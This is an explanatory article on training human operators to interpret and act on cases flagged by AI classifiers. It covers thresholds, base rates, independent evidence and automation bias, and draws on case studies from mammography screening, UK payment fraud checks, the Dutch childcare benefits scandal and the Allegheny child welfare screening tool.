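# Training people to understand and act on cases flagged by AI

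## What is an AI referral, and what does it mean to handle one correctly?

An AI referral is a case that an AI system passes to a person for a decision. The case may be a mammogram, a bank transfer, a benefit claim, a message on a social network or an action that another AI system is about to take. The operator is the person who receives the case and must act on it, such as a radiologist, fraud analyst, caseworker or security officer. Organisations use AI referrals because they have too many cases for people to study each one closely, and because they are unwilling, or not allowed, to let software decide the serious ones alone. Operators need to know what a referral means and how to respond, and both depend on how the system picked the case.

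### How a case becomes a flag

Most such systems contain a classifier, a model that assigns cases to categories. Its developers train it on past cases whose true category they know, such as scans with a biopsy result. It then gives each new case a score, usually between 0 and 1, that is higher the more the case resembles the target category. The software flags the case if its score is above a threshold that people chose in advance.

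A score of 0.95 can be read as a 95 per cent chance that a case belongs to the category only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 95 of every 100 cases with that score do belong. Murić and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, assume perfect calibration for simplicity, but an operator should want evidence of it.

A flagged case is a true positive if it belongs to the category and a false positive if it does not. An unflagged case is a false negative if it belongs to the category and a true negative if it does not. Raising the threshold for flagging reduces false positives but increases false negatives, while lowering it does the opposite and gives operators more work. Because the scores of the two categories usually overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error, and the choice depends on how serious each one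 is. In a worked example, *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) assigns a penalty of 12 to a missed case and 8 to a false alarm. For a machine deciding alone, the threshold that minimizes the expected penalty is then a probability of 8 / (8 + 12), or 0.4. With equal penalties it would be 0.5. An operator who sees many false flags may therefore be seeing the result of a deliberate choice of threshold rather than a broken classifier.

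Four measures describe the result. TP, FP, TN and FN stand for the numbers of true and false positives and negatives.

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN).
- Specificity is the share of all other cases that it leaves alone: TN / (TN + FP).
- The base rate is the share of all cases that truly belong to the category: (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN).
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that truly belong to it: TP / (TP + FP).

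Sensitivity and specificity describe the classifier at one threshold. Positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, also depends on the base rate. It falls as the target becomes rarer, so the same software's flags can be mostly right in one place and mostly wrong in another.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites in Germany, of whom 6.2 in every 1,000 turned out to have breast cancer. The developers set the software's thresholds so that it would tag about 60 per cent of examinations as normal and raise an alert on about 1.5 per cent. The rest got no prediction. The software showed radiologists an alert only after they had read an examination as unsuspicious, and it did so 2,233 times among the 260,739 women in the AI group.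 The radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, and 204 cancer diagnoses followed.

That is roughly 9 cancers per 100 displayed alerts. The true share may be higher, because Eisemann and colleagues could not yet say how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. The figure is also not the software's overall positive predictive value, because the software displayed no alert for examinations that a radiologist had already found suspicious. Radiologists chose case by case whether to use the software, and some authors worked for its vendor, so the figures are a less reliable guide to other sites.

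### Four reasons for a referral

A case may reach a person because its score is high, because the classifier's confidence is low, because a rule requires human sign-off, or because it was selected for a random audit. Operators should draw different conclusions in each situation.

The chance that a flagged case is a true one is called the positive predictive value. It is normally well above the base rate but can still be far below 50%.

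A deferral, by contrast, is the referral of a case on which the classifier is too uncertain. Murić and Minton describe a system with two thresholds. The software rejects every case below the lower threshold and accepts every case above the upper one, and people review the rest. If reviewers never err and the aim is to get as many cases right as possible, then reviewing a case that is true with probability *p* prevents min(*p*, 1 − *p*) errors on average, a quantity that peaks at *p* = 0.5. In their simulations, each with 10,000 artificial cases, lowering the bottom threshold recovered more true cases but required more review. Real reviewers do err, so these gains are an upper limit. Operators could easily miss that nobody reviews the high-scoring cases under this design. They receive the cases on which the classifier's output is least useful, and have to judge them afresh. *Too Much of the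 Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) lists the novelty of a case, alongside low confidence, among the possible grounds for deferral.

When a sign-off rule sends a case to a person, the referral shows only that the rule covers the case. In the German programme, two radiologists read every examination, including those tagged "normal". Among the 154,891 examinations with that tag in the AI group, further assessment confirmed 20 cancers, about 1 in 7,700. Radiologists saw those women's examinations because the rule required it, as the score alone would not have led to a referral.

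Random audits sample cases regardless of score, so the chance that a sampled case is a true one is the base rate of the pool. Verdicts on flagged cases can expose false positives, but missed cases are among those that nobody would otherwise review. A random sample is the direct way to estimate how many cases the classifier missed.

If all four kinds arrive in one list headed "for review", an operator who has just worked through a run of harmless audit cases may approve a flagged case too readily. Another, used to flags, may suspect a problem in a case sent only because a rule required it. An operator who receives a deferral may look for a recommendation that does not exist. The German software displayed its categories separately, and radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged "normal", 30 seconds on one without a prediction and 99 seconds on one with an alert. This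 seems a sensible use of time as long as the tags are right, but a hazard for any woman whose tag is wrong.

### One flagged payment from start to finish

Suppose that on a Monday morning a bank customer in Britain orders a large transfer to an account she has never paid before, and a fraud classifier gives it a score above the threshold. The transfer may be authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks people into sending the money themselves. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates what the bank may do next, and its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) gives the timetable.

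The flag goes to an analyst. The time limit runs from when the bank received the order, regardless of when the analyst opens the case. The bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. If it does not, it can no longer use this power to delay the payment.

The analyst first compares the payment with the customer's history and with whatever the software displays about it. The FCA notes that many customers have erratic patterns for good reasons, and it treats an unusual payment only as a basis for further enquiry. Reasonable grounds for suspicion require an objective factual foundation, which is more than speculation but less than knowledge. Banks should consider both the output of their fraud-detection technology and the circumstances of the individual payment.

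Most of that work is gathering evidence that the classifier never had. *The customer isn't a fraud signal*, an opinion piece in the trade publication The Paypers, argues that fraud models are good at rating a transaction but much weaker at detecting that someone on the phone is coercing the customer. She may pass every security check and truthfully confirm that she authorised the payment. The analyst has to find out what she believes she is paying for and who told her to pay. Once it has reasonable grounds, the bank may hold the money until the end of the fourth business day after the order, here Friday, but only to contact the customer or others who can help, such as the police or the receiving bank.

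The decision is to execute the payment or to refuse it. If the enquiries clear the payment, the bank must release it at once and may not sit on it until Friday. Action also includes telling the customer. By the end of Tuesday she should have notice of the delay, the reason for it and anything the bank needs from her, unless the bank suspects that she is complicit or the law forbids the disclosure. This part can go wrong even when the decision is right, as a New Zealand dispute in the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Fraud check delays well worth the inconvenience, says Banking Ombudsman* (2026) illustrates. A bank held up a customer's $500,000 payment for gold while it checked for a scam, and the price he had to pay rose in the meantime. The scheme found that the bank was entitled to wait. The customer nevertheless accepted $1,500 that the bank offered for the way it had communicated the reason.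 (The scheme did not report whether software or a person first raised the concern.)

Then the analyst writes a record. The FCA's list includes the grounds for suspicion, the length of the delay, the value of the payment, whether it went through, and whether the bank identified the customer as vulnerable.

The last step is feedback to the developers, who can use the outcomes to adjust the threshold or retrain the classifier. But the outcomes are an incomplete sample. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this situation, in which human feedback arrives late and only for cases that the system sent to a person. The feedback may also be wrong. If analysts uphold false flags and the bank files them as confirmed fraud, the developers will train the next version of the classifier on those mistakes.

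### Right and wrong handling

An operator can misjudge a flag in two ways. Upholding an incorrect flag is a case of over-reliance, which means accepting incorrect AI output. Dismissing a correct flag is a case of under-reliance, which means rejecting correct AI output.

A low count of these errors does not always reflect good judgement. An analyst who upholds every flag will never dismiss a right one and, where most flags are right, will have a good record without having judged anything. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that about ten measured only whether people ended up following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Another ten or so used a stricter measure, which compares a person's own judgement with what they do after the AI contradicts it. People get credit for keeping a correct judgement when the advice is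 wrong, or for giving up a wrong one when the advice is correct. The German screening software allows this comparison because radiologists commit to a reading before any alert appears.

Correct handling also depends on what the operator has to decide. A radiologist who accepts an alert is judging that the image deserves another look, not diagnosing cancer. Only 541 of the 1,077 accepted alerts led to a recall for further tests. If the image did deserve another look, accepting the alert was not an error, even if the result was harmless.

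Other failures involve no misjudgement, such as reaching the right conclusion too late. An analyst who correctly recognises a fraud on Wednesday has missed the chance to use the delay if the bank had not established grounds by Tuesday evening.

A referral can also go wrong when the wrong person acts on it, as happened at Kenwood High School in Maryland on 20 October 2025, after software that searches camera images for firearms raised an alert. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 safety staff and a police liaison had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, who received such notifications only for awareness, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived at 7:23 and drew their guns on a student who, as The Baltimore Banner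 reported, had been holding a bag of chips. The reviewers had handled the classifier's mistake correctly within two minutes, but that did not prevent the harm. The district responded with reminders in its annual safety training. It might also have asked why people with no part in the decision received unreviewed alerts.

Sometimes a flag goes unread, or a reviewer makes a decision that no one carries out. The outcome then depends largely on what the system does by default, so operators need to know what that is. If the bank's system releases a payment when nobody responds, an unread flag has the same effect as a dismissed one. If the system holds the payment, an honest customer has to wait.

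### Training the machine and training the person

Developers can reduce these errors by better choosing which cases to send to people, an approach researchers call "learning to defer". *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) describes the usual form, in which developers use past cases, along with the true answers and human experts' answers, to find a rule that keeps both prediction errors and the cost of human intervention low.

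Kaza and colleagues apply a related idea to an existing classifier and allow for human accuracy falling as the workload grows. For each case, their method estimates the expected loss if the machine decides, subtracts the expected loss if a person decides at a given workload, and refers the cases with the largest difference. It repeats the calculation for other workloads and chooses the one with the lowest expected loss. In an experiment with a simulated radar screen, participants classified objects as hostile or not under time pressure, and the method did significantly better than one that chose referrals without using the data on each object. However, the model assumes that operators judge only what they see and don't take into account that the machine referred the case.

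Onboarding instead teaches the person, before the job starts, where a particular system is reliable and where it is not, so that they can use the fact that a case was referred as information.

Improving how the AI chooses which cases to defer does not remove the need for this, because its choices can change how well people perform. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which one class made up 3.21 per cent of the training images. With the system set to defer about a tenth of all scans, the methods deferred between 38 and 48 per cent of the rarer class. The mix of cases in an operator's queue can therefore differ greatly from the mix the system receives. The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 deferred galaxy images each. People whose set consisted heavily of one type were less accurate on that type than people with a more balanced set. Based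 on exploratory evidence, the most likely explanation is that participants expected a mixture and began to doubt their correct answers when the same one kept coming up. Classifying galaxy images is very different from medical or fraud work, and the task required no expertise. But if the explanation also applies in those fields, operators should learn the make-up of their queue before they start.

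## Why does an operator need to know the reasons behind a flag?

An operator who knows what kinds of case are in the queue has a starting estimate for each one. The operator's job is to improve that estimate with further evidence. How much a piece of evidence should change the estimate depends on whether the classifier has already used it, and operators cannot know that unless someone tells them what went into the score.

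### What a second piece of evidence is worth

Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments, or 1 per cent, are fraudulent. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90 per cent flags 90 of them. With a specificity of 95 per cent, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest payments. So 90 of the 585 flags are right, or about 15 per cent.

An analyst now checks each flagged payment by phoning the customer. We assume that this check has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. We also assume that it is independent of the classifier, so a call about a fraudulent payment is equally likely to raise suspicion whether or not the classifier flagged it, and likewise for honest payments. The table contains half-payments because it gives expected numbers.

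| | Fraudulent | Honest | Share fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged payments | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Flagged, and the call raises suspicion | 72 | 49.5 | 59% |
| Flagged, and the call raises none | 18 | 445.5 | 4% |

Odds give the same figures more quickly. Before any evidence, the odds of fraud are 1 to 99. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that result occurs among fraudulent payments than among honest ones. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18, for the flag; 0.80 / 0.10, or 8, for a suspicious call; and 0.20 / 0.90, or about 0.22, for a reassuring call. A flag followed by a suspicious call therefore gives odds of (1/99) × 18 × 8, or about 1.45, which is a probability of 59 per cent.

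Multiplying by 8 is valid only if the check is independent. Suppose the analyst doesn't phone, but opens the case and decides that the payment looks suspicious because it is large and the payee is new. If the classifier flagged the payment for the same reasons, every flagged payment will look suspicious to her, whether it is fraudulent or honest. Her check adds no information, so the chance of fraud stays at about 15 per cent. If she counts it as new evidence, she will think that six in ten of these payments are fraudulent when fewer than two in ten are.

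In practice, an analyst's check often overlaps partly with the classifier's. Suppose her check still comes out positive for 72 of the 90 fraudulent payments, but also for half of the 495 honest ones, because whatever misled the classifier tends to mislead her too. A positive result then raises the chance of fraud only to about 23 per cent. She could not tell from the result alone whether the chance was 23 or 59 per cent.

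The operator needs a list of the data that the classifier had. If it had the payment history but no information about what the customer believes the payments are for, the operator will learn little from rereading the history and much more from calling the customer. The list takes little work to provide because the same one applies to every case the system flags.

### When the case is a deferral

A deferred case with a calibrated score of 0.5 has a 50 per cent chance of being fraudulent. The same independent phone call would raise that chance to 89 per cent if it went badly and lower it to 18 per cent if it went well. An analyst who mistook the case for one of the 15 per cent flags would put those figures at 59 and 4 per cent, and after a call that went well might release a payment with an 18 per cent chance of being fraudulent.

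For a rare category, a score of 0.5 from a calibrated classifier means that it found strong evidence. With no useful information about a payment, the classifier would give it the base rate, 0.01. Raising that to 0.5 takes evidence that multiplies the odds by 99, compared with 18 for an average flag in the example. A score of 0.5 could reflect an absence of evidence only if about half of all cases were true to begin with. An operator therefore needs to know the base rate to interpret the score.

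Rechecking the same data is even less useful for a deferred case than for a flagged one, because the system deferred the case when those data did not settle it. If it did so because the case looked unlike anything in the training data, the score may not be calibrated at all, and the operator should judge the case as if there were no score.

### How radiologists combined AI predictions with their own reading

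Few operators do this arithmetic consciously, but their decisions can still be consistent with it to varying degrees. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues measured this consistency in professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (first posted in July 2023, latest version August 2026).

The experiment had 227 radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. They diagnosed past patients from Stanford's healthcare system. They always saw the chest X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model that gives a probability for each of several findings from the X-ray alone. Most of the conditions being diagnosed have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each answer with the averaged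 opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

One group of 159 participants read 60 different patients' cases, 15 in each of four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The remaining 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. The repeated readings show how a person's opinion of the same patient changed once the AI's prediction was available.

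On its own, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions closed 18 per cent of the usual gap between their answers and the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI never had, brought their answers only 4 per cent closer to the experts' opinion, but it is the kind of evidence that is more useful according to the arithmetic.

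The AI had no effect on average because its gains in some cases offset its losses in others. Its predictions helped when they gave a clearly low probability of a finding, and did harm when the probability was in the uncertain middle range. Radiologists who had been unsure benefited, while those who had been confident that nothing was wrong did worse.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model in which a radiologist's final log-odds are

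*b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading).

Someone who combines the two correctly has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for what they have already seen in the image. In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26, *d* was 0.88, and the likelihood ratio did not account for what the radiologists had already seen. They therefore gave the AI too little weight, so a prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 18 would have multiplied them by about 2. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

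Giving the AI too little weight wastes some of its value, but by itself it should not make anyone perform worse. According to the model, the harm comes from ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's own. Suppose a finding occurs in 10 per cent of patients, and the AI gives one patient a probability of 30 per cent. Taken alone, that is a reason to think the finding more likely. But the radiologist has already noticed a shadow on the X-ray and put the chance at 50 per cent. For an image with such a shadow, 30 per cent may be unusually low, in which case it should bring her estimate down. If she treats it as separate evidence, she raises her estimate instead. The participants made a similar mistake. When the AI's prediction lay between 20 and 60 per cent, they raised their probabilities on average, whereas correct updating would have lowered them.

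The researchers got this result even though their instructions explained that the AI used only the X-ray, gave its accuracy, and showed 50 examples of its output. Participants also had to answer comprehension questions correctly before they could begin. So people need to know the AI's inputs to avoid double counting, but a short briefing on them does not seem to be enough. They may also have to practise using that knowledge on cases.

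The result has limits. The study relied on the opinion of five experts rather than confirmed diagnoses, and its main analysis covers two broad groups of findings. The researchers registered the experiment in advance, but not the updating model. Participants saw probabilities rather than flags, and did not have months to work with the system. Radiologists also differed in ways the averages don't show, and 48 per cent of them improved with the AI.

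The tendency to give AI too little weight may fade in everyday hospital work. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that flags pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of its positive findings at first and 12 per cent by the second year. Patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have rejected fewer findings because they had learned how often the software was right, or because they had stopped looking as hard, and agreement rates alone are not enough to tell which.

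Agarwal and colleagues conclude that as long as radiologists combine the evidence this badly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, and the physician Eric Topol have since argued for a clear separation of roles, in an editorial announced by RSNA (2025), the Radiological Society of North America. But Agarwal and colleagues also found that many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI assistance if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. Separation is hardly an option for flags that a person must review anyway, so the alternative is to teach people to combine the evidence better.

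### The argument from the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute

Operators may need practice to avoid double counting, but the only thing they need to know about the classifier for this is what its inputs were. Some regulators want them to know much more, including which factors produced each score they see. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), argues for this in guidance it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, a research body. *Task 5* of the guidance covers operators, whom it calls "implementers". It includes a training syllabus, but the argument for understanding doesn't depend on the syllabus.

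Operators need to know the reasons behind a flag partly so that they can check it. An operator who knows which factors produced a result can judge whether it is reasonable given those factors, and can check it against other information. Suppose a benefit claim gets a high score because the claimant's stated income fell sharply. An operator who knows this can look for a redundancy letter, while one who has only the score must go through the whole file without knowing which entry is in doubt.

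The guidance also points out that a classifier's output is based on correlations across a population, not on the person's actual circumstances. For example, most people whose recorded income falls sharply may have misreported it, but a particular claimant may have lost her job. An operator who knows the pattern behind the flag can check whether it applies to her, which the classifier could not do if it had no data on job losses.

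The claimant may also want or need an explanation. The ICO expects operators to give well-founded arguments in terms that the people affected can understand and assess. Telling a claimant that the system gave her a high score does not meet that standard, and neither would telling her, accurately, that 15 per cent of such flags are right.

The guidance argues for these claims but does not test them. The argument that knowing the reasons helps operators check a flag fails if operators who know them catch no more errors than those who don't. The duty to justify a decision to the person affected would still apply, because someone who has lost a benefit needs a ground she can dispute, even if the decision was correct. The guidance predates the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose data protection provisions are now all in force, so organisations should check for a revised text before relying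 on its wording.

### A score without reasons: Dutch childcare benefits

The best-known example of operators working without knowing the reasons behind a flag comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of childcare benefit fraud. The scandal involved, among other things, a classifier that selected applications for review, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

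The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, described the system in a July 2020 report. From 2013, the tax authorities used a "risk classification model" trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider, and produced a score between 0 and 1. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores by hand. A reviewer might check some of the data without contacting the applicant, or ask for more information by phone, by letter or at a counter.

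*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021), citing the data protection authority's report, states that the reviewers had no information about why an application had scored high. One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The government told Amnesty that taking citizenship into account was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this because the indicator contributed to the score whether or not the applicant had Dutch citizenship. In a letter to parliament, the junior minister responsible recalled having endorsed the data protection authority's conclusions (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

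The ICO's argument fits this case well. A reviewer who knew that a parent's score was high because of the long distance to her childcare provider could have asked her about it, and might have learned that the provider was next to her workplace. Without knowing the reason, a reviewer could only make a general request for evidence. Amnesty reports that parents who tried to find out which information was wrong or missing often got no answer. It says this was because the tax authorities refused to explain their decisions, but reviewers who did not know the reasons could hardly have given them.

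Reviewers could also have counted nationality twice. The data protection authority found that staff looked at an applicant's nationality during manual review. They had a proper reason to, because the right to benefits depends partly on nationality and residence status. But if a reviewer also treated a foreign nationality as grounds for extra doubt, they would have had no way of knowing that the score already included it. Neither report establishes that reviewers reasoned like this.

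It also mattered what the score measured. The model estimated the risk that an application was incorrect, and an application could be incorrect simply because a signature was missing. A high score was therefore not evidence that the applicant intended to deceive anyone. Reviewers could nevertheless label an application as fraudulent, and according to Amnesty, parents who had made minor administrative errors in good faith ended up accused of fraud.

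Even so, the case is weaker evidence for the value of knowing the reasons than it may appear, because there was no comparison group of reviewers who knew them. Much of the harm also had other causes. Parents had to repay large sums at once over small mistakes. The tax authorities had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to fund the anti-fraud operation, which rewarded accusations whether or not they were correct. People who owed more than €3,000 could also be labelled as showing "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without any verification, and those with that label could not repay in instalments. Amnesty does not claim that the model caused all of the harm.

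Giving operators the reasons for a flag helps to correct a bad reason only if they can recognise it as bad and have the authority to act on it. Staff at the Dutch tax authorities were already selecting people by nationality outside the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants who held it. If their colleagues had seen "not a Dutch citizen" next to a high score, some might have objected, but others might have taken it as confirmation of what they already believed.

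### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, operators also worked with a score and no reasons, but they did much better. Workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to "screen in" for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records to estimate how likely the children are to be removed from their home and how likely they are to be the subject of another report. It shows the higher of the two risks as a score from 1 to 20. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

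For some time, a technical fault fed wrong data into the tool. Database queries returned zeros in place of other values, such as a family's history with the child welfare system. Most of the displayed scores were still close to the correct ones, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores the workers saw and what the workers did. Their data covered 11,802 calls, excluding those on which workers had no discretion.

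The workers took the tool into account but did not always follow it. Before its introduction they had screened in 58 per cent of the calls that would have earned the mandatory label, and afterwards they screened in 71 per cent. They still declined to screen in 34 per cent of the calls displayed as mandatory, and 43 per cent of those that carried the label by mistake, even though each override took a supervisor's approval.

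They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Of the calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. Among the calls that were investigated, the social workers who visited the families opened a case or provided services in more than half of those with a score that was too low, and in 15 per cent of the others. So the hotline workers seem to have picked out families who needed attention.

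De-Arteaga and colleagues could only observe what had happened, and did not vary the working conditions to find out what made the difference. The recalculated score is also a prediction, so departing from a wrong score does not prove that the decision was right. Of the wrongly labelled calls, 57 per cent still went to investigation, perhaps some for good reasons and others because of the label.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer some likely explanations. The workers had heard the call, which was not part of the tool's input. They could open the original records, which still showed the correct values where the tool had received zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and it is an open question whether people hired later would do as well.

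The records complicate the rule about double counting. The tool drew on the same records, so if it had been working properly, a worker who reached the same conclusion from them would have added nothing. But the tool was malfunctioning, and rereading the source is very useful for discovering that a classifier received the wrong data, even though it can't confirm how the classifier weighs its data. An operator needs to know the inputs both to avoid double counting and to catch such errors, since only someone who knows that prior child welfare history goes into the score will think to compare a low score with a long history.

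### Might error rates and independent evidence matter more?

One objection to the ICO's position is that an organisation with limited time to prepare its operators should spend it teaching them how often the flags are right and how to get evidence that the classifier did not have. The Allegheny workers' experience supports this objection, because they corrected many scores without having reasons for the scores. The calculation at the start of this section did not use a reason for any individual flag either. It used the classifier's error rates, the base rate, the reliability of the phone call, and the assurance that the call was independent. Doctors use blood tests similarly, and few could explain the chemistry.

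Showing reasons may even do harm. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered what would have happened if the tool had displayed the values behind its score. Workers might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the tidy summary without opening the original records and missed more of the families whose scores were too low. Nobody tested this in Allegheny, but a study described by RSNA gives the worry some experimental support. Physicians who saw explanations for the individual case tended to trust the AI's diagnosis faster, whether it was right or wrong.

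The objection is a strong argument for independent evidence but a weaker one for leaving the reasons out. The arithmetic and the Allegheny study both support the need for independent evidence, and so, more modestly, does the benefit that radiologists got from clinical history. But the Dutch reviewers could also get evidence that the model lacked, by phoning parents and requesting documents, and that access is not much use to someone who does not know what to ask about.

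Error rates are also limited because they average over very different flags. In the earlier example, 90 of the 585 flagged payments are fraudulent, or about 15 per cent. Suppose that 300 of the 585 scored high mainly because the amount was unusually large, and that only 9 of these are fraudulent, because customers who buy houses make large payments too. The other 285 scored high mainly because the payee's account is a few days old, and 81 of these are fraudulent. An analyst who knows the main reason for a flag can start her investigation from a fraud rate of 3 per cent for a large amount or 28 per cent for a new account.

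This works only if someone has counted how often each reason is right. Otherwise the analyst will rely on how convincing a reason sounds, and a large payment may well sound more alarming than a new account. The displayed reason must also be what actually raised the score. If an organisation hasn't established both, the objection is right about priorities, and operators are better off with a list of inputs, an accurate figure for how often the flags are correct, and time to gather evidence of their own.

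An operator who knows only the system's error rate cannot explain a flag to the person it affects. A parent whose benefit has stopped can supply a redundancy letter or a missing signature if someone tells her what the problem is.

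## How do people mishandle flagged cases?

An operator can know how often the flags are right and what data the classifier used, and still handle a flag badly. Some people accept a wrong suggestion, while others dismiss a correct one because so many before it were false. Cases can also go wrong when nobody misjudges them, for instance because flags arrive faster than staff can read them or because nobody acts on a reviewer's decision. The most precise measurements come from breast screening, because researchers can follow the women for years and find out who had cancer.

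### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Researchers usually attribute over-reliance to automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for this by having 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they presented as an AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast findings and helping doctors decide what to do next. The researchers simulated the AI so they could choose when it would be wrong. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the following 40 were not. The group sizes below come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

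| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were about equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time.

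An organisation that compared only overall accuracy could easily overlook this difference. If the AI were wrong only 5 per cent of the time and the radiologists behaved as they did in the experiment, the inexperienced group would be right on 77 per cent of all mammograms and the very experienced group on 80 per cent. Those totals are similar, although the inexperienced group would be much worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

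The experiment probably doesn't give a reliable estimate of the effect's size. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports that the researchers did not compare these results with the radiologists' performance without AI. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest, in which case the AI did not cause all of the drop. The 30 per cent error rate was also high enough to give the radiologists a good chance to notice that the system was unreliable, and they might be less careful with a better one. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have had the opposite effect and encouraged them to trust the system.

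A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 cases, with and without AI. When the AI had marked something harmless as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI's marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Experience therefore seems to protect people from false findings, though with so few readers it is hard to say how well.

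### When the software marks nothing

People can also rely too much on the absence of a flag. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot experiment by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues. Ten mammography readers read cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The readers' median sensitivity on those cancers was 71 per cent without the tool and 39 per cent with it.

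Eye-tracking cameras showed that when readers had the tool, their eyes settled on these images slightly less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). These differences partly explain the drop but seem too small to account for all of it. Some readers may have noticed the cancer and then decided it was harmless because the tool had not marked it.

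False marks did much less damage. On the 14 cases where the tool had marked something harmless, readers' specificity rose from 21 to 39 per cent. One normal mammogram had three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 per cent. Six of the ten readers marked something on it for recall when they read it unaided, but only two did when they could see the tool's marks. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. Because everyone read without the tool first, the order of the two rounds may also have affected the results.

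The experiment is a reason to worry about the German screening programme, where radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination that the software had tagged as normal. But it doesn't show that AI makes screening worse overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, points out that the evidence of harm comes from small or non-randomised studies, while the evidence of benefit includes large trials. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44 per cent less reading. The AI may still have led them to miss some cancers, but fewer than it helped them find.

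### Dismissing a correct flag

In British breast screening, two people read every mammogram. Some centres send a case to arbitration, a further review for the final decision, only if the readers disagree. Others send every case in which at least one reader wants to recall the woman for more tests. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens at arbitration if AI replaces the second reader.

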